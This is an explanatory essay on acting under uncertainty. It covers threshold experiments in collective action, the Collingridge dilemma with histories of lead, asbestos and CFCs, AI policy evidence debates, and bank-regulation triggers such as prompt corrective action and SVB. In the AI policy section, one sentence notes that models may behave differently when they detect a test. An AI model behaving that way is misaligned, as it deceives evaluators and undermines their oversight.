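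The critical width depends on the stakes. If each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the critical width would have been 100 chips, and in theory even the widest range in the table would have allowed cooperation. Uncertainty about the threshold brings back free riding only when each party's own share of the extra safety is worth less to it than what it gives up. For a danger that could kill everyone, that share might be worth almost any sacrifice, provided each party believes in the danger. A laboratory can't test this with real losses. Barrett and Dannenberg gave every student a separate €20 so that nobody would lose money overall.

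### Warnings that arrive halfway

Players in the chip game made only one decision, so they could not react to one another or to news. Hurlstone, White and Newell returned to ten rounds in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people from an Australian university in groups of six. Each player had $40, and a group whose contributions fell short of the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. With the threshold at $120, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, their chance was 42%.

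This effect is much milder than in the chip game, partly because every dollar adds some safety if the threshold may lie anywhere above zero, whereas the first 100 chips added none when the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Contributions also held up better, falling by about 15% instead of half. Being able to watch the others contribute may have helped.

Some groups received a surprise warning after five rounds that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 didn't help, and those groups had a 38% chance of avoiding the loss. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, players gave more in the remaining rounds, and their groups had a 61% chance. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 42% and 61% could be luck. Even the groups with the narrowest range mostly aimed for the middle of it. They would have been completely safe if each player had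 given $22, which is $2 more than the fair share, but only two of the ten groups gave that much.

People may also learn from a warning that the threshold is closer than they thought. For *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same three researchers recruited 750 people online, with an average age of about 40, and put them in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens worth £0.50 each. All 25 groups reached the target when it was known to be 100 tokens, but only 64% did when it was known to be 150.

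Players may therefore fail to cooperate even when the threshold is sharp, if staying on the safe side of it requires large contributions. With a target of 100, a player who gives a fair share keeps 20 tokens if the others do the same and 2 if they don't, while a player who gives nothing keeps 4. If we ignore the chance to adjust between rounds, giving the fair share has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the others give theirs is above one-ninth. With a target of 150, a player who gives the fair share keeps 10 tokens or 1, and that probability must be above one-third.

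Uncertainty about the threshold did little harm at the lower target. Groups told that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 gave about as much as those told it was exactly 100, and 80% of them gave at least 100. Uncertainty did clear harm at the higher target, where only 28% of the groups facing a range of 100 to 200 gave at least 150.

Other groups started with the range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was between 145 and 155. They gave much more from then on, but only 36% reached 150, which was not reliably better than the 28% among groups that had faced the higher range from the start. Five players could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had given fewer than 50 before learning this could no longer reach 150.

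Players in all these games had advantages that councils and governments lack. The experimenters told them the range, nobody disputed it, and any loss fell during the session on the same people who had saved the money. Barrett and Dannenberg's students also played five practice rounds before the real one. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told IPS that groups that failed could get better by playing again, but a catastrophe that happens once doesn't allow a second try. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that real tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to trigger action.

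Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that scientists can narrow the uncertainty enough, and suggest changing countries' incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that haven't joined it. A country that would lose more from these restrictions than it would gain by free riding will want to join as long as the others do, wherever the threshold lies. Their evidence is the treaty's history, since neither of their experiments included such a penalty.

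## Histories of technologies controlled too early or too late: the Collingridge dilemma

The volunteers in those experiments knew from the start what they stood to lose, but people who adopt a new technology usually don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, they may depend on it. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University and described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

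People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about or foresee them and are able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the polluted air or the lead in petrol. Decades later everybody could see the harms, but control had become "costly and slow", a phrase from Collingridge's book quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

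The Collingridge dilemma differs from the council's problem in two ways. A council that waits for a better estimate of sea-level rise keeps its option value, because it can still build the barrier next year, whereas a government that waits to regulate a spreading technology loses some of its options as the technology gets harder to change. The council also knew what kind of harm to expect and could estimate its probability. Collingridge thought that people judging a new technology could not list the possible outcomes, so they could not calculate expected costs. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and looked for ways to limit the damage errors cause.

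### How a technology becomes hard to change

Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the loss of control over a technology. It happens mainly because other technologies adapt to the original one. Once refineries, garages and suburbs all depend on the car, changing the car means changing them too.

Genus and Stirling explain that competition can make this worse. When rival firms or countries all believe that one technology is the future, they compete to improve it and stop exploring alternatives. Experts can add to the problem, because governments and large organisations commission much of the expertise on technologies they already use. Collingridge found such experts too optimistic and too absorbed in technical questions. He also studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects tend to have long lead times, large units,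 high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Their scale may make them cheaper to run, but it also makes mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

Forecasts can entrench a technology too. Suppose an electricity company fears blackouts more than idle power stations, so it plans for high growth in demand. It builds large stations, customers get used to plentiful power and buy electric heaters, and demand rises to the forecast level. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. The forecast looks accurate, but the company might never have needed the stations if it had spent the money on insulating houses.

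### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage in the meantime. In practice this favours low fixed costs, many small units over a few large ones, and moving in small steps while watching the results. He advised against any decision that people cannot take in steps.

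Corrigibility usually costs extra, as Collingridge acknowledged. Suppose the electricity company will need either 1,000 or 500 megawatts in ten years, with equal probability. A single 1,000-megawatt station costs 1,000, and the company must order it now. Small stations cost 20% more per megawatt, but the company can add them as demand grows. They cost 1,200 if demand is high and 600 if it is low, or 900 on average, so they are the better choice despite the higher price per megawatt.

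Croy objects that nobody can make this comparison without the kind of prediction that Collingridge ruled out. In the example, small stations are cheaper only if the chance of low demand is above one in three, and a company that knew nothing about future demand could not tell whether flexibility was worth the extra 20%. Mistakes may also be rare or trivial, and some goals, such as a cure for AIDS, are urgent enough to justify a less flexible course. Croy instead advises developers to pursue several approaches at once while knowledge is scarce, and to make sure that some are easy to correct.

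The objection is sound, but rough odds are often enough to make a decision. A company that thinks the chance of low demand is between 40% and 80% can choose the small stations without a more precise estimate.

### Lead in petrol

Collingridge used lead in petrol as one of his cases, and he supervised McEvoy's (1979) thesis on removing it. Oil companies in the United States began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment.

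Engine compression and fuel octane ratings then rose together from the 1920s to the 1970s, according to the US Department of Energy's *Engine Compression Ratio and Gasoline Octane Rating Diverge* (2018). An engine with higher compression gets more work out of each litre of fuel, but it knocks unless the fuel has a higher octane rating. A government that suddenly removed the lead would have left many drivers with engines unsuited to the remaining fuel.

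The two trends diverged after 1973, when the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to use less lead. New cars could soon run on unleaded petrol, but the old ones stayed on the road. If drivers replace one car in fifteen each year, about half the old cars are still running seven or eight years later. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

This slow removal fits the dilemma well, but the early years fit it less well because experts warned of the harm. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a conference in 1925 that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes his prediction that conditions would worsen very gradually. Ethanol was also an alternative. According to Kovarik's *ETHYL*, blending in 15–20% ethanol had about the same effect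 as adding three grams of the lead compound to a gallon of petrol. In 1926 the US Public Health Service nevertheless found no good reason for a ban.

Henderson had predicted a harm that was very hard to detect. In the 1970s the American researcher Herbert Needleman measured lead in milk teeth from thousands of children. Sutton, in a history for *Chemistry World*, reports that the more exposed children had an average IQ four points lower. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, far too little for a parent or doctor to notice in one child. A comparison of two groups of 50 children could easily miss the difference, because its typical error would be 3 points. With 200 children in each group, the error falls to 1.5 points.

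Commercial interests also shaped what people knew about lead. The leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s was Robert Kehoe, a medical adviser to the additive's manufacturer. His findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure, and Genus and Stirling report that the dominance of a field by a few experts became known as the "Kehoe" problem. When Needleman's results began to appear in 1979, the Lead Industries Association asked Congress to abandon or delay legislation on leaded petrol. In 2002 a lawsuit forced the industry to hand over tens of thousands of documents, which Kovarik says it then had sealed. A regulator who waits for better evidence should therefore consider who will produce it and whether they have a stake in the result.

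### Asbestos and the ozone layer

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) includes the history of asbestos, which is among the best-known cases of late action. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain began to regulate the dust in factories in 1931 and banned the last form still permitted in 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure, and it still killed about 2,500 people a year in Britain in the 2010s. Because of this delay, a regulator watching the death rate sees the results of choices made a generation earlier.

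Governments acted to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, much sooner relative to the harm. CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until 1974, when chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that they could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts such newly discovered ways of causing harm among the hardest to control. Scientists need time to test the claim, and companies whose products are at stake may present their objections as science. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

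In the first version of the Montreal Protocol, richer countries agreed only to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to stop production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996, with more time for poorer countries. The treaty requires them to review its controls at least every four years in light of the science, and they can tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. Governments could therefore start cutting production before anyone had settled how large the cuts would need to be.

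The protocol is a precaution that can be corrected, and its parties have already corrected for a side effect. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those as well. The damage to the ozone layer is much harder to reverse. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s. Governments also had some luck, because substitutes were feasible and a small number of companies made most of the CFCs.

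### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Histories of late action can make early action look safer than it is. For its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency chose cases in which people had ignored early warnings. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. According to PreventionWeb, five stories in the second volume, from 2013, do show the benefits of a quick response. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, in the same volume, looks for precautions that proved unnecessary.

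Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and other sources. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

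| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the US swine flu vaccination of 1976, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a blight that came back in a milder form.

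Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but they did not count missed warnings in the same way. The share of alarms that were false also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Without those, they found 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, so one alarm in eight was false. If all 32 unsettled risks turned out not to exist, 36 of the 64 alarms, more than half, would be false. Such cases may stay unsettled for a long time, because it is hard to prove that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

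The definition also leaves out some harmful overreactions. Rules that are far too strict for a real risk do not count as false alarms, and neither does the scare over the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell. The sample misses unnecessary rules that nobody wrote about. On the other hand, critics of regulation had good reason to publicise their strongest examples, and almost a third of the cases were real risks.

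Nuclear power is the most debatable entry. Some critics say the United States overreacted to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. Hansen and Tickner reject this, partly because reactor orders had already collapsed for financial reasons and partly because of radioactive waste. *Social Control of Technological Risks* presents nuclear power as a well-managed risk, perhaps with too much precaution. It estimates that the Chernobyl disaster will eventually kill about 4,000 people, and that coal-fired electricity killed 13,200 in the United States in 2010 alone. If fear of reactors kept coal plants running, the precaution caused deaths. Hansen and Tickner have a category for cases in which reducing one risk could raise another, but they did not put nuclear power in it.

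False alarms did less damage when the precaution was easy to withdraw. The US government required a warning label on saccharin in 1977, after the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, and dropped the requirement once scientists concluded that the mechanism did not apply to people. Swine flu vaccination, by contrast, was irreversible for the 40 million people who had received it.

### Knowledge and control by degrees

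The dilemma is less severe if people can predict a technology's effects while they can still control it. Croy points out that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the first cars. On this view, most technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor already beyond control.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* supports this with the record since Collingridge wrote. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, may emit a well-known pollutant, which regulators can limit without understanding the process. Regulators still tend to act late, but they catch up, which is good enough unless nature collapses suddenly or irreversibly first.

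Control may be unusually strong where harm is hard to predict. Airlines and nuclear plants rely on standard procedures, trained staff and several layers of backup. In the 1970s, biologists paused some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, to assess the danger. They then resumed it under stricter laboratory rules. They could do this because the work depended largely on public money and the researchers formed a small, close community. No catastrophe followed, but this could reflect either good judgment of the risk or luck.

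Genus and Stirling are more concerned with power. They credit Collingridge with recognising that experts can be biased, but find that he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. They also see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which call for fast, large-scale change.

Powerful interests have more influence over decisions when the facts are uncertain. When nobody knows how many fish can safely be caught, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, and boats catch too many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* takes this example from Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who studied the management of natural resources. The ignorance in the first half of Collingridge's dilemma can therefore persist partly because some people benefit from it.

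The law review article classes AI with the technologies that are hardest to regulate, which are loosely defined and have effects that depend on how people use them. A rule for "AI" may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, and developers may be able to avoid it with small changes to their products.

### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

Bengio and colleagues say the evidence dilemma arises because AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Collingridge thought that early control was easy but hard to justify, whereas Bengio and colleagues warn that the early rule may itself become entrenched.

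Researchers have solid data on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, but for many risks from future AI abilities they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Meanwhile, AI is acquiring some features that Collingridge associated with entrenchment, including hundreds of billions of dollars of announced investment in data centres. Some decisions also cannot be corrected. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them.

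AI developers have sometimes taken precautions without conclusive evidence of danger. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers can relax these safeguards if better tests show no danger.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of powerful AI models. The bill led to a public argument about evidence, in which many of the bill's critics called for "evidence-based policy". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote that this implied there was no evidence that AI models posed catastrophic risks, and that lawmakers should therefore leave such risks alone until they learned more.

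Transformer replied that the clearest evidence would be the catastrophe itself, which everyone hopes never to see. It added that if lawmakers start only when a dangerous ability appears and then need another 24 months, the law may come too late.

The two sides are closer than the slogan suggests. Some researchers who called for evidence-based policy proposed a plan that would match particular findings about AI to particular responses. Transformer noted that this closely resembles if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if a specified condition is met. Transformer called for a law requiring companies to write and keep such commitments, as SB 1047 would have done. But it argued that it was too early for the law to set their content, because nobody knew well enough which abilities to look for or how to test for them.

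Waiting for evidence is also a decision, and its risk depends on how soon the evidence will come and who will supply it. With leaded petrol, the wait lasted half a century, and for much of that time the dominant expert had ties to the industry. AI developers hold much of the information about their own systems, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important parts of it private. Governments could therefore start by requiring developers to disclose test results and admit outside testers. This requirement would be far less disruptive than a pause, and a legislature could repeal it if the danger proved small. It could also shorten the wait for evidence, though less so if models behave differently when they detect a test.

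## The record of automatic triggers in bank regulation

A supervisor who finds a weak bank can close it or give it more time. Suppose closing it now costs the public 10. If the supervisor waits, the bank recovers with probability 0.6, and otherwise it fails later and costs 30. Waiting costs 0.4 × 30 = 12 on average, so the supervisor should close the bank now.

Now suppose the official in charge will have left the job before half of the possible failures happen, and counts only the earlier ones. To this official, waiting costs 6 and closing costs 10, so the official waits. Anyone who expects to miss more than one-sixth of the failures would do the same. Economists call it forbearance when a supervisor chooses not to act even though the condition for action is met. It seldom looks foolish at the time; in this example, the bank recovers six times out of ten.

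Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave a different reason for binding officials, which applies even to officials who care about the whole future. In its example, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. Suppose a group of houses there is worth 3 to its owners, floods would do 15 of damage to them, and levees cost 10. Once the houses are standing, levees cost less than the flood damage, so the government builds levees. The owners foresee this and build, and the public pays 10 to protect houses worth 3. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, nobody would build houses there and the public would pay nothing.

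This is an example of time inconsistency, which occurs when the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives bank regulation as one example. Even if patience is the cheapest way to deal with one weak bank, other bankers will notice and take more risk.

A binding rule can help with both problems. A penalty of more than 4 for breaking it would make the departing official close the bank. The second problem is harder, because bankers have to believe the rule will hold when their own bank is in trouble.

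### Prompt corrective action

The United States adopted a rule of this kind in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, had examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, the regulators' efforts neither restored the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problems. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work with banks informally. GAO judged that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and proposed a "tripwire system" that would require them to act.

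Banks were also more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. This is weaker evidence, because regulators may have used those powers where they expected them to work.

Congress chose capital as the main indicator. A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets at their stated value and paid its debts. A bank with 100 of assets and 95 of debts has capital of 5, or 5% of its assets, which is roughly its leverage ratio. Risk-based ratios divide capital by a total in which safe assets, such as government bonds, count for less. The law, called prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five bands and requires stronger measures in each lower band. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* says the purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which covers insured depositors when a bank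 fails.

| Band | Total risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as replacing managers |
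| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

*The main ratios in 2011. Regulators have since raised some of them.*

A bank enters the lowest band when its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets. It enters one of the two bands above that if it fails any one of that band's capital ratios. Regulators can also move a bank down a band for unsafe practices, but the law does not require them to.

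Closing a bank while its equity is still 2% of its assets should cost the deposit insurance fund nothing, if those assets are worth their book value.

### What happened after 2008

The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed all 569 banks that fell into the three lowest bands between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Position in September 2010 | Banks |
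|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Open, but still undercapitalized or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open and on neither list | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. If a bank closed with assets of 100 on its books and debts of 98, a loss of 27.7 would mean that the fund recovered only about 70 from those assets. Part of the difference came from selling assets in a crisis, but the books had plainly overstated their value.

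Another 25 banks failed without first entering any of the three bands, and their median loss was 29.1%. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that prompt corrective action lowered losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trigger gave few false alarms, since at most 30 of the 569 banks, about 5%, had returned to health. This also suggests that it fired late, because a trigger that is almost never wrong requires a lot of evidence before it fires. Of the 270 banks that failed, nearly half had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less, and 40% had skipped the first of the three bands and entered the process at a lower one.

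Capital lags other signs of trouble. When a builder falls behind on a loan, the bank's income drops first, and its capital falls only when the bank later writes down the loan. At the start of 2006, bad loans and repossessed property made up 0.7% of assets at the banks that would later fail and 0.5% at comparable healthy banks. By the end of 2007, the figures were 3.2% and 1.0%. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010, so a trigger based on bad loans could have fired a year or two earlier.

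It would also have fired far more often at banks that were going to survive. In GAO's model, a typical bank had a 2.8% chance of failing within a year, and one whose bad loans were one standard deviation higher had a 7.8% chance. Among banks at that higher level, about twelve would survive the year for each one that failed. Whether that is too many depends on the action the trigger requires. Ordering twelve sound banks to stop paying dividends for a year might be acceptable, but closing them would not.

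Supervisors had warning of most failures. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time between listing and failure was 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22% for later failures, which suggests that supervisors were learning.

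The US Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) similarly reported that regulators had applied prompt corrective action properly, but that its reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn had limited its effectiveness.

The rule still had benefits. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers. GAO's comparison of losses covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any failures that this extra capital prevented. The 90-day deadline also gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids, and it helped state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to delay.

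In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. Of the 29 specialists it surveyed, 23 wanted to change the rule. The most popular proposals were to account for each bank's risks, raise the capital ratios, and add a second indicator. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) recommended a ratio that measures how well a bank can cover its bad assets.

The regulators formed a working group and decided not to ask Congress for triggers beyond capital. A separate 2010 law told the Federal Reserve to set standards for early intervention at large banks, based on capital and other measures. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it.

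### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, held deposits for technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

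The bank put much of this money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities. These were unlikely to default, but they lose market value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about 20% of its value if new bonds start to pay 4%. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25% to 4.5% between March and December 2022.

Accounting rules let a bank ignore falls in the market value of securities that it intends to hold until they mature. Silicon Valley Bank had $98 billion of these securities at the end of 2021, and its capital a year later was $15.5 billion. A 16% fall in their value would have equalled all of that capital without changing the bank's capital ratio.

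GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the bank's parent company had a capital ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size. Under the rules before 2019, the parent would have had to count losses on another group of securities, those it might sell. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, this would have lowered the parent's capital by $1.9 billion. Its ratio would then have been roughly 10.5%, still well above the level at which regulators had to act.

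On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's deposits. Requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March, and California's regulator closed the bank. Washington Mutual, by comparison, lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008. Prompt corrective action allows 90 days for closing a critically undercapitalized bank, but Silicon Valley Bank was closed two days after the announcement without ever triggering the process. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its deposit insurance fund at $20 billion and later at $16.1 billion.

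As in 2008, supervisors already knew about many of the problems. From 2019 the Federal Reserve issued 54 formal findings about weaknesses at the bank's parent, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar firms. Six findings in November 2021 concerned the management of liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash on demand. From July 2022 the company repeatedly failed its own liquidity tests. Supervisors did not downgrade its ratings until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

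The Federal Reserve concluded that its staff had kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus while the bank deteriorated. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. A firm order in November 2021 would have come before interest rates rose, but by August 2022 part of the damage had occurred.

A second trigger might have helped, but probably not one based on bad loans, the kind that the 2008 crisis suggested. Silicon Valley Bank had very safe borrowers, so that trigger would not have gone off either. One standard indicator even made the bank's funding look stable, because it counted large uninsured deposits as reliable. FDIC officials made a similar objection to new triggers when they told GAO that the factors behind past crises may not matter in the next one. Rapid growth might have worked as an indicator, since the bank's assets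 grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with 33% for the median bank in a group of 19 peers.

The causes of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure are still in dispute. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review partly blamed looser rules adopted in 2018 and 2019. *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026) announced the first results of a new review by an outside firm, Starling. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, that review blames a culture of risk aversion and scattered decision-making among supervisors, and rejects deregulation as a cause.

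Members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already questioned Starling's independence because of its apparent ties to the official who designed the 2019 changes. Campbell (2026) points out in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the first results also rest on three earlier government reviews. The results are a reinterpretation of known facts, and both sides agree that supervisors acted too slowly.

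### A buffer for the whole banking system

Prompt corrective action applies to one bank at a time. After 2008, regulators also wanted a trigger for the whole system that would make banks build up capital during a lending boom so that they could draw on it in the bust. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that is normally between 0% and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

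The committee's indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. A country's statisticians add up what households and non-financial companies owe and divide the total by a year's national income. They then estimate the long-run trend in this ratio, and the gap is the ratio minus the trend. If y is the ratio in each quarter and τ is the trend, the method chooses the values of τ that make

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

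as small as possible. The first sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the second keeps it smooth. Economists who study ordinary business cycles with quarterly data usually set λ at 1,600. The Basel Committee set it at 400,000, on the assumption that credit cycles last about four times as long, because the right value grows with the fourth power of the length and 4⁴ × 1,600 is about 410,000. For each quarter, the calculation uses only data up to that date, since a regulator cannot know the future.

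The buffer guide is zero while the gap is below 2 percentage points, then rises in a straight line to 2.5% at a gap of 10. If credit is 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 and the guide is 2.5 × (6 − 2)/8 = 1.25%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 would need another 12.5 of capital. Regulators normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect at once.

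National authorities do not have to follow the guide. They calculate it, consider other evidence, and explain their decision, an arrangement called guided discretion.

The case for the gap rests mainly on its record before past crises. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, compared many indicators and found that the gap was the best signal for building up capital. It was a poor signal for releasing the buffer, and for that they preferred measures that react at once, such as the extra interest that risky borrowers pay.

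Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the estimated trend, whose latest values change as new quarters of data arrive. A regulator could follow the guide exactly and learn years later that it had mistaken trend growth for a boom, or a boom for trend growth.

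The gap can also rise because GDP falls, even if credit doesn't grow. Suppose credit stands at 150% of GDP and a recession shrinks GDP by 4% while debts stay the same. The ratio rises to about 156%. If the gap was already above 2 and stays below 10, the guide rises by almost two percentage points. Repullo and Saurina (2011) warned in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* that following the gap mechanically would tend to raise capital requirements when growth is low and lower them when it is high.

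A long boom also distorts the trend. Suppose the ratio climbs to 200% and falls to 170% after a crash, with the trend then at 185%. The gap is −15 percentage points. If the trend hardly moved, a new boom could add debt worth 17% of GDP before the guide rose above zero.

By early 2020 only about a dozen countries, most of them in Europe, had a buffer above zero. The United States had never used its own. This was partly a failure of the indicator, because in many countries the gap had been negative since the last crash. But some authorities did not follow the guide even when the gap was high. China's gap was far above 10 points in 2016, and its buffer stayed at zero. No general banking crisis followed in the next few years, so the authorities may have been right to ignore the guide, or they may have been lucky.

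Britain, by contrast, used its discretion to raise its buffer to 1% while the guide was at zero, because officials looked at other signs of risk.

When the pandemic struck in March 2020, Britain and Sweden cut their buffers to zero, in Sweden's case from 2.5%. Most countries had no buffer to release. Lending indicators could not have predicted the pandemic, and the episode strengthened the argument for holding a buffer in normal times. The normal rate is now 2% in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and 1% in Australia. The Basel Committee endorsed this practice in 2022 as an option for any country.

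A standing buffer largely spares regulators from having to detect a boom in time, but it imposes a steady cost on banks. At a rate of 2%, a bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 must hold an extra 20 of capital every year, whether or not trouble is near. This follows the act-now rule. Regulators can withdraw the buffer overnight, so option value gives them little reason to wait before imposing it.

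### Binding rules and guided discretion

The two systems failed for different reasons. Prompt corrective action required regulators to take a stated action at each reading, and they largely did, but the readings came too late to prevent heavy losses to the insurance fund. The countercyclical buffer had an indicator that could give years of warning, but it was unreliable and nobody was obliged to act on it. As a result, banks in most countries had no buffer to release when they needed one.

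A binding rule based on the gap would not have solved this, because it would have forced China to act but kept Britain's buffer at zero. Discretion is most useful when the indicator is poor, which is also when officials can most easily justify waiting.

Federal Reserve officials told GAO that examiners need discretion to adapt to each bank and to new kinds of risk. Their guidance listed ten factors for examiners to consider before enforcement but set no limit on the number of open findings. GAO asked for measurable criteria, and the Federal Reserve agreed. GAO also urged Congress to consider triggers based on measures other than capital. It cites a Bank for International Settlements report that favours rules that set a minimum response and leave supervisors free to do more.

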